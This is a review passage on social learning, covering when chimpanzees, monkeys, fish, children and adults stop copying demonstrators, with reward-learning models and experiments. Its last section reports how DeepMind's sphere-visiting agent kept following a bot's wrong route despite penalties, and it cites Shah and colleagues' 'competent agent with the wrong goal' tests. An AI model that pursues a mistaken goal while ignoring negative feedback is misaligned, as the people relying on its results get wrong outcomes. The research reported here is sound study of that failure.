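The chimpanzees used their familiar token in about 60 per cent of trades. In the rest, they chose the demonstrator's token more often than the third kind, but only when the demonstrator received banana. They had not learned this preference from their own rewards, because the experimenters gave them carrot whichever token they used. On their first choice after watching, however, the preference was only a trend.

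This design also meant that the copied action earned the demonstrator more than it earned the copier. The chimpanzees showed no clear sign of copying less as a result over the 20 trials, but they lost nothing by copying, since their familiar token also earned carrot. The experiment can't show whether they would have stopped if copying had left them worse off.

Children may pay more attention than chimpanzees do to what others earn. *Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees* (Vale, Flynn and colleagues, 2017) compared 90 children aged four and five with 69 chimpanzees on similar tasks. In the main experiment, participants learned what one token was worth and then watched a trained member of their group trade another. Each token earned chimpanzees either one piece of carrot or four pieces of apple, and children either one plain sticker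 or four larger, sparkly ones. Participants could then trade both tokens.

The children were most likely to use the demonstrator's token when it earned a lot and their own earned little, which fits Schlag's proportional imitation. The chimpanzees' choices seemed to depend only on what their own token had earned, which fits "copy if dissatisfied". But both results are very uncertain. A high reward for the demonstrator multiplied a child's odds of using the new token by about 10, with an 89 per cent interval from 1.4 to 77. For chimpanzees, the estimate was close to one, meaning no effect, but the interval ran from about one-ninth to 12, so the experiment can't rule out that the demonstrator's payoff matters a great deal to them. Vale and colleagues also didn't test the difference between the species directly, and a model that ignored the rewards predicted each species' choices about as well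 as one that included them.

The tokens also kept their values during the test, so a child could have tried both and chosen the better one without learning anything from the demonstrator. Comparison with children tested alone gave only weak evidence against this explanation. A second experiment avoided the problem by counting how many trades a participant saw before first trying the new token. Children tried it after seeing fewer trades when it earned a lot, and what their own token earned made no clear difference. Chimpanzees did not show this pattern.

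Wild monkeys have been observed over more attempts. In *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017) gave panamá fruits to a group of 25 white-faced capuchins in Costa Rica over 75 days. A hard husk and stinging hairs protect the seeds, and most of the group had little or no experience of the fruit. The researchers recorded seven techniques on 1,441 fruits. The best, introduced by an immigrant male, was to split the fruit along its seam with the canine teeth. It worked 89 per cent of the time and took about 70 seconds on average, while chewing a hole worked 66 per cent of the time and took more than five minutes. The seam technique became the most common in the group.

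To find out why, the researchers fitted a learning model to each monkey's choices. The monkey has a score $A$ for each technique, which changes after an attempt with payoff $\pi$:

$$A_{t+1}=(1-\phi)A_t+\phi\,\pi_t$$

The payoff is zero if the fruit stays shut, and otherwise higher the faster it opens. A larger $\phi$ means that recent results count for more. The chance of choosing a technique is then

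$$P=(1-\gamma)\,I+\gamma\,S$$

where $I$ is the chance based on the monkey's own scores and $S$ is the chance based on what it has seen others do in the past 14 days, including how well it worked. The average $\gamma$ was 0.14, so a monkey's own experience had about six times the weight of what it saw. Even so, a model with social learning explained the choices much better than one without it. Social information can matter a great deal if a monkey would rarely discover the best technique alone.

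The model also gives a rough idea of how quickly the monkeys gave up on a failing technique. The average $\phi$ was 0.15, so a technique that stopped working would lose more than half its score after five failures in a row. It would take two failures for the monkey with the highest value and nine for the monkey with the lowest. Older monkeys tended to be slower to change. The formula treats copied and self-taught techniques alike, so it needs no special rule for abandoning a demonstrator.

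Nearly all the adults tried the seam technique, but they typically settled on whatever worked best for them. Younger juveniles didn't use it, probably because their mouths were too small and weak. The capuchins also favoured techniques they had seen work, although the estimate of this preference is uncertain. The study covered only one group. Older monkeys were both better at opening fruit and more likely to be copied, so it is hard to tell whether observers responded to success or to age.

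Vervet monkeys in South Africa gave similar results. Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021), in *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, offered unshelled peanuts to two wild groups with 53 members in total. In the larger group, cracking the shell from the side with the mouth worked 47 per cent of the time, compared with 8 and 5 per cent for the other two techniques, and it became the most common technique. The best-fitting model combined several kinds of social learning, and the most important influences were the observed payoff and the demonstrator's rank. These two influences are hard to separate because high-ranking monkeys also opened more peanuts, and the plausible values for each included no effect. Nearly all the data came from one group, which opened 2,104 peanuts, compared with 45 in the other.

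A population can also adopt the better technique without any animal comparing demonstrators' payoffs. Canteloup and colleagues describe research on great tits, which tend to copy the most common technique but are highly sensitive to their own payoffs.

Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish, show the clearest response to a demonstrator's failure. They prefer to eat the client's protective mucus, but the client may leave if they do. Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020), in *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, simulated this with plastic plates that held prawn and fish flakes, which cleaners like less than prawn. Ten juveniles watched an adult lose access to the plate whenever it ate prawn. Ten others saw the plates move away without an adult feeding from them. When the juveniles fed from the plates themselves, those that had watched the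 adult ate more flakes than the others.

The juveniles had learned from the adult's mistake without repeating it. The number of flakes the adult ate had no clear effect on them, and in another experiment, juveniles didn't copy an adult's arbitrary colour preference. Both groups could also learn from their own results during the test, so that doesn't explain the difference between them. The experiment doesn't show whether a juvenile that had learned to trust an adult would stop following it.

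Honeybees may try to stop a failing demonstrator. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes a signal that followers use to interrupt a dancer, including when the dancer advertises a dangerous or inferior food source. A follower can do this only if it recognises the place from the dance and already knows something about it.

### Copying to their cost

In one well-known experiment, guppies kept an inefficient habit after the fish that introduced it were gone. Laland and Williams (1998), in *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy*, trained small groups to take a long route to a feeder although a shorter one was available. They then gradually replaced the trained fish with untrained ones. Three days after the last trained fish was gone, the groups still often took the long route. Untrained fish that swam with these groups also learned the short route more slowly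 than fish that foraged alone.

Bates and Chappell (2002), in *Inhibition of optimal behavior by social transmission in the guppy*, repeated the experiment and then tested each untrained fish by itself. The same fish that took the long route in a group tended to take the short one alone. They had learned the better route and apparently stayed with the shoal because it was safer, not because they failed to notice that their information was outdated. Copying made them swim farther, but it may not have harmed them overall if it also lowered their risk from predators.

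The distinction matters for stopping because a fish that hasn't learned the short route needs more experience of it, while a fish that stays for company needs a safe way to leave. In *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy* (Brown and Laland, 2002), guppies learned to escape from danger by watching demonstrators. They overwhelmingly took the demonstrators' route while the demonstrators were there, but used both routes equally once the demonstrators were gone. They still escaped faster than guppies without trained demonstrators, so they had kept something useful without keeping the demonstrators' choice of route.

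Following a crowd can also lead animals to poorer food. Canteloup and colleagues cite an experiment in which nine-spined sticklebacks chose the feeder that most other fish preferred, even though another was more rewarding. The review *Social Information Transmission in Animals* describes experiments in which fish and birds followed a large group when they had no other information, but preferred a few animals that were feeding to many that weren't. Crowds seem most likely to mislead animals that can't see how well the crowd is doing.

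Chimpanzees can also persist with an inefficient behaviour because they are reluctant to give up a method they already use. Vale and colleagues mention studies in which chimpanzees kept using an inefficient method after others had shown them a quick and easy one, and generally switched only when their own became difficult to perform. These animals copied too little, but the same reluctance could preserve a copied mistake once it became a habit, because the animal would no longer need to watch the demonstrator to keep making it.

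Copying can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Honeybees that follow dances have to wait for a dancer and usually need several trips to find the food. In the simulations of *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs*, dances still helped colonies collect more food under almost all conditions, except when food patches lasted only a day. The benefit grew as the patches lasted longer. A bee that gave up after one unsuccessful trip would often abandon useful directions.

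### Could simple associative learning explain all this?

The main objection to explaining these results with evolved copying rules is that associative learning might produce the same behaviour. In associative learning, an animal connects events that occur together and repeats actions that bring food. A stickleback that has often found food near other feeding fish could learn to approach them. If its memory of its own feeder faded, it would follow the other fish instead, without any rule about outdated information. A capuchin could drop a copied technique simply because the technique had stopped producing food. Kendal and colleagues accept that an animal need not know it is following a strategy, but still regard such strategies as products of evolution.

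In *A four-questions perspective on public information use in sticklebacks (Gasterosteidae)*, Webster, Chouinard-Thuly and colleagues (2019) tested 945 sticklebacks from five genera. Only nine-spined sticklebacks and their close relatives clearly used the feeding success of others to find the richer feeder. Three-spined sticklebacks, which often live in the same waters, did not. The researchers found no difference between the two species in the other kinds of learning they tested, including conditioning, so a general ability to form associations can't easily explain why only one of them could do this task.

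They also raised young nine-spined sticklebacks for five months, either alone or in groups, and found no difference in how well the fish later used others' feeding success. If the skill depended on learning that feeding neighbours mean food, the fish raised alone should have done worse. But only 15 of those fish reached the test, and the researchers had caught them in the wild, where they might already have learned it. In another study, both nine-spined and three-spined sticklebacks learned within weeks to treat other fish's behaviour as a sign that food was coming.

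Webster and colleagues leave open whether evolution changed what the fish perceive, what they pay attention to or how they think. An inherited tendency to watch feeding fish could combine with ordinary associative learning to produce the species difference, so the difference doesn't require an inherited rule for when to copy. It provides even less evidence about when fish stop copying, because none of these tests made the demonstrators' information unreliable and then tracked the observer's own results. Learning from reward remains the simpler explanation for stopping, and *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* makes a similar case for how people learn whom to copy.

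## When do people stop copying?

David Schultner, Lucas Molleman and Björn Lindström argue in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* that people learn when to copy others just as they learn which foods taste good. People come to trust crowds more if following them brings rewards, and less if it doesn't. The rival view is that people follow fixed rules, such as copying the majority. The researchers compared these views in six experiments with 1,941 people.

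### How rewards change trust

Their social feature learning model describes someone choosing between options, such as a red square and a blue one. The value of an option depends on its colour and on how many other people chose it:

$$Q=w_{\text{colour}}+s_{\text{others}}\,w_{\text{others}}$$

Here $w_{\text{colour}}$ is what the person has learned about that colour, and $s_{\text{others}}$ is the share of other people who chose the option, minus the average share. If 80 per cent chose blue, $s_{\text{others}}$ is 0.3 for blue and −0.3 for red. The weight $w_{\text{others}}$ is the person's trust in the crowd. If it falls below zero, the crowd's favourite looks worse than the alternative. The chance of picking an option is proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the person pick the higher-valued option more consistently.

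After a choice earns a reward $R$, both weights change:

$$w_{\text{colour}}\leftarrow w_{\text{colour}}+\alpha\,(R-Q)$$

$$w_{\text{others}}\leftarrow w_{\text{others}}+\alpha\,(R-Q)\,s_{\text{others}}$$

The difference $R-Q$ is how much better the result was than expected, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the person learns.

Suppose that red usually pays and blue usually doesn't, but 80 per cent of other people choose blue. A newcomer starts with no opinion about either colour and a trust of 0.2 in the crowd. With $\alpha=0.2$, four trials might go like this:

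| Trial | Choice | Reward | Expected value | Weight on red afterwards | Trust in others afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue, with the crowd | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.196 |
| 2 | Red, against it | 1 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.133 |
| 3 | Red, against it | 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| 4 | Red, against it | 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.044 |

Following the crowd and getting nothing hardly reduced the newcomer's trust, because they had expected almost nothing. Going against the crowd and winning reduced it far more. If the newcomer now had to choose between two unfamiliar colours, with $\beta$ at 0.1, they would have a 57 per cent chance of siding with an 80 per cent majority, down from 77 per cent at the start. Two more wins on red would push trust just below zero.

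In the first experiment, 285 people made 50 choices between two colours, one that paid 80 per cent of the time and one that paid 20 per cent. Before each choice, they saw computer-generated choices presented as those of 100 earlier participants. The majority usually favoured the better colour for half the participants and the worse colour for the rest. Everyone then chose between two new colours that paid equally often. On the first of these choices, 92 per cent of those who had seen a good majority followed the new majority, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen a bad one.

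Participants who had seen a misleading majority chose against it more often than the roughly 50 per cent expected if they had simply ignored it. With two options, a guide that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right. With four options, 50 per cent of the participants who had seen a misleading majority picked the least popular option, and only 14 per cent followed the majority.

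Participants used other people's payoffs in the same way as their choices. In one experiment, they saw the average amount that others had earned from each colour. The regression results imply that about 97 per cent followed the higher payoff on the first new choice if this cue had been reliable, and about 34 per cent if it had been misleading. In another experiment, participants saw both choices and payoffs, but only one of these predicted their own reward. When the two cues later conflicted, participants tended to follow the one that had predicted their reward. Whether people copy successful others may therefore depend on whether doing so has worked before.

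Trust in other people also carried over to an unrelated task. After the colour choices, 388 participants estimated how many animals had appeared on a screen, saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. Those who had seen a good majority typically moved 36 per cent of the way towards the other estimate, and those who had seen a bad majority moved 27 per cent. The other estimate was always closer to the truth, so this learned mistrust made people discount good advice from someone who had never misled them.

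The last experiment found that learning with a good guide can leave a person knowing less about the task itself, and so less prepared if the guide fails. Participants learned about one pair of colours with a helpful majority and another pair alone, and did equally well on both. Schultner and colleagues then removed the majority and asked them to choose between the better colour from each pair, which had been rewarded equally often. A typical participant chose the one they had learned about alone roughly 65 per cent of the time. The model predicts this because it splits the credit for each reward between the colour and the majority.

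In simulations, 100 agents that learned in this way put less weight on others' choices and more on others' current payoffs when the world changed more often. They relied more on others' choices when a wrong choice could kill them. These patterns match what evolutionary models predict for inherited rules, but here they arose within a single lifetime.

The guides in all six experiments were good or bad from start to finish, so nobody had to notice a good guide starting to fail. According to the model, if someone's trust has reached 0.4 and they face a new pair of colours every time, following the crowd and getting nothing lowers that trust by only 0.007. It would take about 38 such failures in a row to halve it. Going against the crowd and winning lowers trust by 0.067. Following and failing would lower it by the same amount if a failure took away a point instead of giving nothing. A person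 who always follows might therefore take a very long time to lose trust in a failing guide unless its mistakes cause losses.

### What a demonstration leaves behind

Trust determines how much a demonstration matters, but there are different views of what the demonstration changes in the learner. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared three. On the first view, called decision biasing, seeing someone choose $d$ makes the learner more likely to choose it next time:

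$$\pi(d)\leftarrow\pi(d)+\alpha_i\,[1-\pi(d)]$$

Here $\pi(d)$ is the learner's chance of choosing $d$ and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of imitation. The learner's opinion of $d$ stays the same. Another view is that the learner works out what the demonstrator seems to value, stores this separately and uses it to bias later choices. The remaining view, value shaping, treats the demonstrator's choice as if it were a reward for the learner:

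$$Q(d)\leftarrow Q(d)+\alpha_i\,[1-Q(d)]$$

The version that fitted best also lowers the value of the option that the demonstrator rejected.

In two experiments with 24 and 44 people, participants chose between symbols that won or lost a point, and sometimes saw another player's choice without its result. A computer set that player's choices, picking the better symbol 80 per cent of the time for a skilled player and 20 per cent for an unskilled one. Value shaping best explained how people learned from the skilled player. When the player was unskilled, a model that left out the other player's choices fit best. The skilled player's choices also influenced several of people's later choices in a row, which decision biasing can't explain.

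Najar and colleagues didn't test what happens when a skilled demonstrator gets worse, but the three accounts imply different results. If demonstrations only bias decisions, their influence ends almost as soon as the person stops watching. If the person keeps a separate record of the demonstrator's values, that record gradually shifts towards the bad option, but the person can set it aside without losing their own knowledge. Under value shaping, the bad demonstrations change the person's own preferences, and the change remains after the demonstrator leaves.

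The damage can build up quickly. Suppose a learner correctly values the better symbol at 0.4 and the worse one at −0.4. With an imitation strength of 0.1, four demonstrations of the worse symbol in a row would make the learner prefer it. The learner would then have to unlearn that preference through its own wins and losses.

People seem to protect themselves by adjusting how strongly they imitate. In one model, imitation grows stronger each time the demonstrator picks the option the learner already thinks is best, and weaker each time the two disagree. This model explained people's choices better than one with a fixed strength of imitation, and it doesn't require learners to see the demonstrator's results.

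Agreement is a risky test, though, because demonstrations also change the opinion that the learner uses to judge them. Suppose imitation strength has reached 0.5, and each disagreement reduces it by a fifth. The first bad demonstration lowers it to 0.4, which is still strong enough to reverse the learner's preference. The next bad demonstration then counts as agreement, and imitation grows stronger again. The test also gives no warning when the world changes and the learner's knowledge is as outdated as the demonstrator's.

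The protection against unskilled players was incomplete. In the second experiment, where each participant met only one kind of player, a skilled player raised the share of correct choices by 5 percentage points compared with learning alone, and an unskilled one lowered it by 4. Participants in the first experiment met both kinds and were better at ignoring the unskilled one, perhaps because they could compare the two.

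Smaller differences in skill are harder to notice. Najar and colleagues also analysed data from 302 people who watched a demonstrator who was right about 60 or about 84 per cent of the time. On average, people adjusted how strongly they imitated only if they knew the demonstrator's score on an intelligence test. *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning*, which describes an experiment of the same design, suggests that this varies with people's own reasoning ability. Participants in the top two-thirds on a reasoning test copied the better demonstrator more even without seeing the score, whereas those in the bottom third did so only when they could see it.

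The colour experiments count against simple value shaping. If every recommendation acted as an extra reward, people should have preferred the good colour the crowd had recommended to an equally good one they had learned about alone, but they preferred the one they had learned about alone. Schultner and colleagues also found that their model fitted behaviour better than value shaping in every experiment. But their participants saw the crowd before each choice in the learning phase, while Najar's often made several choices in a row without seeing the other player. A lasting influence would show during those runs of choices. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* is a natural place to look for a decisive test.

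Its models include a learner that treats agreement as a reward and one that simply tries to copy while also seeking money. Both should tend to repeat an observed choice even after losing money on it, but only the first should come to like whatever tends to accompany agreement.

### Misleading partners, high stakes and low confidence

A demonstrator who is doing well can still mislead people. In *Joint Action and Reward-Seeking in a Social Probability-Learning Task*, Yosef and Deák (2025) had pairs of students play an ice-fishing game on a touchscreen. The three holes yielded a catch 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, but each player's best hole was the partner's worst. Players took turns and could see each other's catches. Other students played opposite someone who only pressed a button between turns.

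Students with a real partner chose their own worst hole about 8 percentage points more often than those without one, presumably because they kept seeing it pay for the partner. This gap shrank sharply in a second game of 100 turns. Unlike the chimpanzees in Leipzig, these students lost money by copying, and their own results eventually outweighed the partner's visible success. That took many turns, even though they got a reward or a miss after every choice.

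Partners also tended to choose their own best holes at similar rates. Yosef and Deák suggest that players had stopped copying particular choices but still copied the strategy behind them. With only 16 pairs, the evidence for this is limited.

Copying a demonstrator's goal can work when copying the action would fail. In *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025) had people watch a mentor who always knew which kind of fish was valuable. Sometimes the mentor took a boat with a 20 per cent chance of catching it because the only other boat had no chance. Participants then chose between that boat and one with an 80 per cent chance. Copying the mentor's latest action would lead them to the worse boat, but working out which fish the mentor wanted would lead them to the better one. The 226 participants made the choice that fitted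 the mentor's goal 62 per cent of the time.

Levy and colleagues expected people to think harder about the goal when more money was at stake, but increasing the reward tenfold made no difference. Working out the goal may have been too easy for the stakes to matter. The mentor was also never wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher stakes would make people abandon a bad demonstrator sooner.

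Confidence has a clearer effect. In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (2011), Morgan, Rendell and colleagues gave 255 people tasks such as deciding whether two shapes were the same object seen from different angles. People were more likely to switch to a majority's answer when they were less sure of their own. This helped them because they were wrong more often when they felt unsure. They also chose to see others' answers more often when a question was hard or when examining it themselves reduced their bonus.

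As people practiced over 60 questions, their earnings from working alone rose and they became less likely to consult one or three other people, though they consulted groups of five as often as before. It is sensible to copy less as one's own skill improves, but a demonstrator can get worse while the learner's skill stays the same.

In another task, Morgan and colleagues told participants their own rank and that of a possible demonstrator. Participants copied high-ranking demonstrators most, especially when they were doing badly themselves. They rarely copied low-ranking demonstrators, however badly they were doing themselves. Outside a laboratory, people don't have accurate rankings for most demonstrators.

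### Leaving a good demonstrator too soon

Many people stop copying early when they can choose when to stop. In *When to stop social learning from a predecessor in an information-foraging task*, Suganuma, Naito and colleagues (2025) paired 185 students with a computer demonstrator that had a 15-trial head start on a task with 30 options. For the first 15 of their own 100 trials, the students watched and received whatever the demonstrator earned. They could then start choosing for themselves at any time up to trial 61, but could not go back to watching.

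At least half of the students left the demonstrator at the first opportunity. Students who could see only the demonstrator's rewards stayed longer than those who could see its choices, and 11 per cent of the rewards-only group stayed until the limit. They had good reason to stay, because they were earning money but not learning how to earn it themselves.

After leaving, students who had seen only choices or only rewards did worse than their demonstrators over the same period. Those who had seen both did about as well as the demonstrator on average but were less likely to find the best option. About half of them made choices that had little in common with what they had watched. Suganuma and colleagues suggest that boredom and a preference for action may explain the early departures. The demonstrator was still improving, so leaving early does not show that a person has detected a failure.

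Other experiments found a similar preference for working alone. *Selectivity in social and asocial learning* describes a paid design task in which about three-quarters of adults chose to learn by themselves even though the task was complex. Cruz y Celis Peniche used a farming game with 240 adults to test whether people avoid copying because it feels risky, and concluded that this was unlikely.

People may also learn less than they could from a demonstrator's failures. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology*, participants who saw poor examples consulted them as often as others consulted good ones, but did no better than people who learned alone. Simple computer programs could use the same poor examples to improve. The colour experiments were easier because a bad choice between two colours identifies the good one, while a badly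 designed tool rules out only one of many possible designs.

### Whom children stop trusting

Young children can trust a person less after that person makes a mistake. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard experiment, in which one adult names familiar objects correctly and another names them wrongly. Preschool children then prefer the accurate adult's names for new objects.

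A speaker's past mistakes can outweigh their confidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers chose between facts from a confident speaker and a hesitant one. Without any other information, they sided with the confident speaker 59 per cent of the time. This fell to about 40 per cent when the confident speaker had earlier made mistakes about familiar animals. Both results differ from chance, but many children still sided with a speaker they had heard make mistakes.

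Children consider more than accuracy when choosing whom to learn from. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character said only things that had to be true, which taught the children nothing, while another offered information they couldn't check. By the age of five, children consistently preferred to learn from the informative character. This preference makes sense when there is something to learn, but it could lead children to favour a confident guesser over someone who says little. According to *Development of strategic social information seeking*, children also favour people who resemble them, such as those with the same accent, when nothing suggests that one person is more accurate than another.

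Some researchers doubt that past accuracy guides trust as much as these experiments suggest. In *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020) note that people may rely on simpler habits than tracking accuracy. They tested schoolchildren and students with two sources they used every day, a teacher and the Internet. A familiar source has a long history that a few errors may not outweigh. The standard experiment also gives the child a second informant, so it measures whether the child switches to a better one. To stop copying, a child with only one informant would have to work out the answer alone, which is harder.

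### Why children copy useless steps

Children who are careful about whom they believe can still copy actions uncritically. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult retrieved a reward from a transparent puzzle box using some actions that visibly had no effect. Children aged three and four copied the useless actions along with the necessary ones, while chimpanzees skipped them. Researchers call this overimitation, and *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that it begins at around 14 months. Adults copy useless actions even more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

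Reward gives a child little reason to stop copying, because the box opens every time and the useless tap on the lid seems to be part of what worked. The child can discover that the tap was unnecessary only by leaving it out, and that discovery saves only a moment's effort.

There are three main explanations for why children copy unnecessary actions. One is that they misread cause and effect, and assume that anything an adult does on purpose must be necessary. Another is that they see the actions as a convention, the proper way to do it, like clinking glasses before drinking. The third is that they copy to be like the adult or to belong to the same group.

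These explanations make different predictions about what will end the copying. A child who has misread the mechanism should drop a step after learning that the box opens without it. A child who is following a convention should keep the step even after learning this, but drop it if the task is clearly only about getting the reward. A child who wants to affiliate should copy less when the demonstrator is unpleasant or there is nobody to please.

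*Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* supports the idea that people copy useless actions because they misread what causes the result. Children copied more of these actions when the tool also did something useful, and when they had already failed at the task. Either could make a useless action look necessary. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of overimitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the demonstrator. A wish to please the demonstrator can't easily explain that, although people may follow a convention even when nobody is watching.

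*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* notes that children adjust how closely they copy depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social custom. This is part of the evidence that they copy some actions because they see them as conventions. They would not make this adjustment if they copied only because they misunderstood which actions cause the result.

Different explanations may be right at different moments. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but preferred the kind one once they knew the task had more than one solution. Affiliation seems to have mattered only after the children realised they had a choice. Showing a child another way to do the task may therefore reduce useless copying more than showing that the demonstrator is a poor example to follow.

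## Does an agent trained beside an expert notice when the expert goes wrong?

DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent kept copying its guide's wrong turns, even though it lost a point for each one and its network received every penalty as an input. Children who copy a useless tap on a puzzle box, by contrast, lose only a moment, because the box still opens. The 2022 preprint *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* and the 2023 journal article by Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the agent and explain in detail how it was trained, which helps to show why it was so good at copying and so bad at checking its guide.

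### A task that punishes guessing

The simulated landscape, GoalCycle3D, extends a simpler grid game by Ndousse and colleagues. Each episode has a new arrangement of hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent has 1,800 time steps to visit the spheres in a hidden order, in either direction, repeating the order as many times as it can. It always earns one point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns a point for entering the correct next sphere and loses a point for entering a wrong one. After a mistake, it continues as if it had just entered its first sphere.

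In a game with five spheres, each sphere has two right neighbours and two wrong ones, so a player choosing at random has an even chance of being right on its second visit. After that, its direction is set, and only one of the other four spheres is right. A player that always chose at random would lose an average of 0.2 points per sphere, so it would do better to avoid the spheres. A player that remembered its results and planned its moves could work out the order with about two penalties on average and three at most.

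A scripted expert bot offers an easier solution. It knows the order and always heads for the right sphere.

### What the agent needed to learn from the expert

The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with four main additions. First, they gave its network a memory that carries information from one time step to the next. Second, they added an "attention loss", which trained the network to predict the bot's position relative to the agent and so pushed it to keep track of the bot. Third, they used "expert dropout", making the bot vanish and reappear at random during each episode so that the agent had to remember the route. Fourth, they made the worlds larger, rougher and more cluttered as the agent improved.

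Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered, training each version from ten random starting points. Agents without a bot, without memory or without the attention loss scored zero on new tasks with five spheres. Those without a bot learned to stay away from the spheres, which was the better choice by the arithmetic above. Those without the attention loss treated the bot as part of the background.

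Agents trained without expert dropout could always see the expert bot. They scored higher early in training, but they couldn't continue the route after it left. Adaptive difficulty mattered mainly in complicated worlds. Agents that faced the hardest settings from the start barely learned, and those that got a random mix of difficulties did worse than those whose tasks grew harder with their ability.

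### A score for using the expert

The researchers measured how much an agent gained from the expert with a score they call cultural transmission:

$$CT=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{half}}+A_{\text{full}}\right)-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

$E$ is the expert's own score in an episode. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the agent's score when the expert stays throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ its score when the expert leaves halfway, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ its score alone. Suppose the expert earns 20 points:

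| Agent | Alone | Expert stays | Expert leaves halfway | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't do the task and ignores the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows but doesn't remember | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Solves the task alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A value near zero can therefore mean that the agent is very poor at the task or that it no longer needs help, and we can tell which only from its score. The formula also depends on the expert being worth copying. If the expert went the wrong way and scored −20, an agent that copied and remembered its route would also score −20, both with the expert and after it left. Dividing one negative number by the other would give this agent a perfect 1.

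### Four phases of training

In a small, empty world with four spheres and no adaptive difficulty, the agent went through four phases. At first it explored and learned to move, but its score improved little. It then learned to follow the bot, and cultural transmission rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route when the bot was gone, and cultural transmission rose to nearly 1.

In the last phase, cultural transmission fell back towards zero while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order itself by trying out possible orders and then repeating the right one. It did better than the bot, which always went through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge was enough. Agents trained without a bot never reached this stage, so learning to follow the bot seems to have been a step towards finding the order without it.

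The researchers prevented this last phase when they trained their main agent, because they wanted to study copying and an agent that can solve the task alone gains little from copying. They kept the expert useful with adaptive difficulty, which made the tasks harder whenever cultural transmission rose above an upper limit and easier when it fell below a lower one. In one run, they changed only the size of the world, which grew from 16 to 37 metres across. Cultural transmission rose close to 1 and then stayed above 0.7, and the agent never became independent.

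The training procedure kept moving the agent to tasks on which it depended on the expert, so the agent had little chance to develop the skill it would need if the expert failed. In simulations by Collins and colleagues, relying on an AI caused people to lose the ability to learn alone, but this agent may never have acquired that ability.

### What happened when the expert went wrong

After more than 300 hours of training, the main agent copied very faithfully. In 1,000 trials, the bot demonstrated one of two equally good directions around the spheres, and every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction it had seen. The agent could also learn from recordings of a human player, although it had trained only with bots.

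The researchers then showed the agent bad demonstrations. In one episode, the bot took a wrong route for the first half and then disappeared. The agent followed it and kept repeating the wrong route on its own. The same memory that let the agent benefit from a good expert long after the expert had gone also preserved a bad expert's mistakes.

The episode in which the bot started well and went wrong halfway is more telling. By then the agent had spent 900 steps on a route that earned points, and other tests showed that it could continue such a route from memory if the bot vanished. It could have kept earning points by repeating that route, without exploring, but it followed the bot onto the wrong one.

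Each of these tests is a single illustrated episode, so they show that the failure can happen and not how often it does.

One unit in the agent's memory may help explain why the penalties had so little effect. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that this unit's activity jumped whenever the agent entered a sphere. A penalty made the jump smaller when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was present. The researchers suggest that the unit reflects an expectation of reward. If so, the agent may have kept expecting reward from a sphere because the expert was there, even after a penalty. This is only one unit, observed in a few episodes, and the researchers didn't test whether it controls the agent's choices.

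### Tolerating noise is a different skill

The agent coped well when the expert bot moved erratically. The researchers added random noise to the bot's movements, a disturbance the agent had never encountered in training. The agent could work out the route and remember it until the noise exceeded about 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, it could still succeed by following the bot while the bot was present, but it no longer remembered the route well. Above that level, the bot's behaviour was too poor to be useful.

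A noisy expert is still trying to reach the right spheres, so this result is not good evidence that the agent could handle unreliable experts. The expert's detours are random, and a learner can ignore them and still find the right route. Suppose an expert goes to the right next sphere 70 per cent of the time and to each of three others 10 per cent of the time. A learner that copies the expert's most common move from each sphere will soon have the right order, without using its own rewards.

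Unlike a noisy expert, an expert with the wrong order moves smoothly and consistently, so the same learner would settle on the wrong order with great confidence. Only the penalties show that the order is wrong. An agent that is better at filtering out noise may copy a wrong expert even more accurately, so a test with noisy demonstrators is weak evidence of whether an agent will stop copying one that is wrong.

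### A competent agent with the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues tested the same agent more systematically. They paired it in turn with an expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong next sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres across that contained five spheres, and the bot no longer dropped out. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this game. An agent that follows an anti-expert through 20 spheres gains one point for the first and loses one for each of the other 19, for a total of −18.

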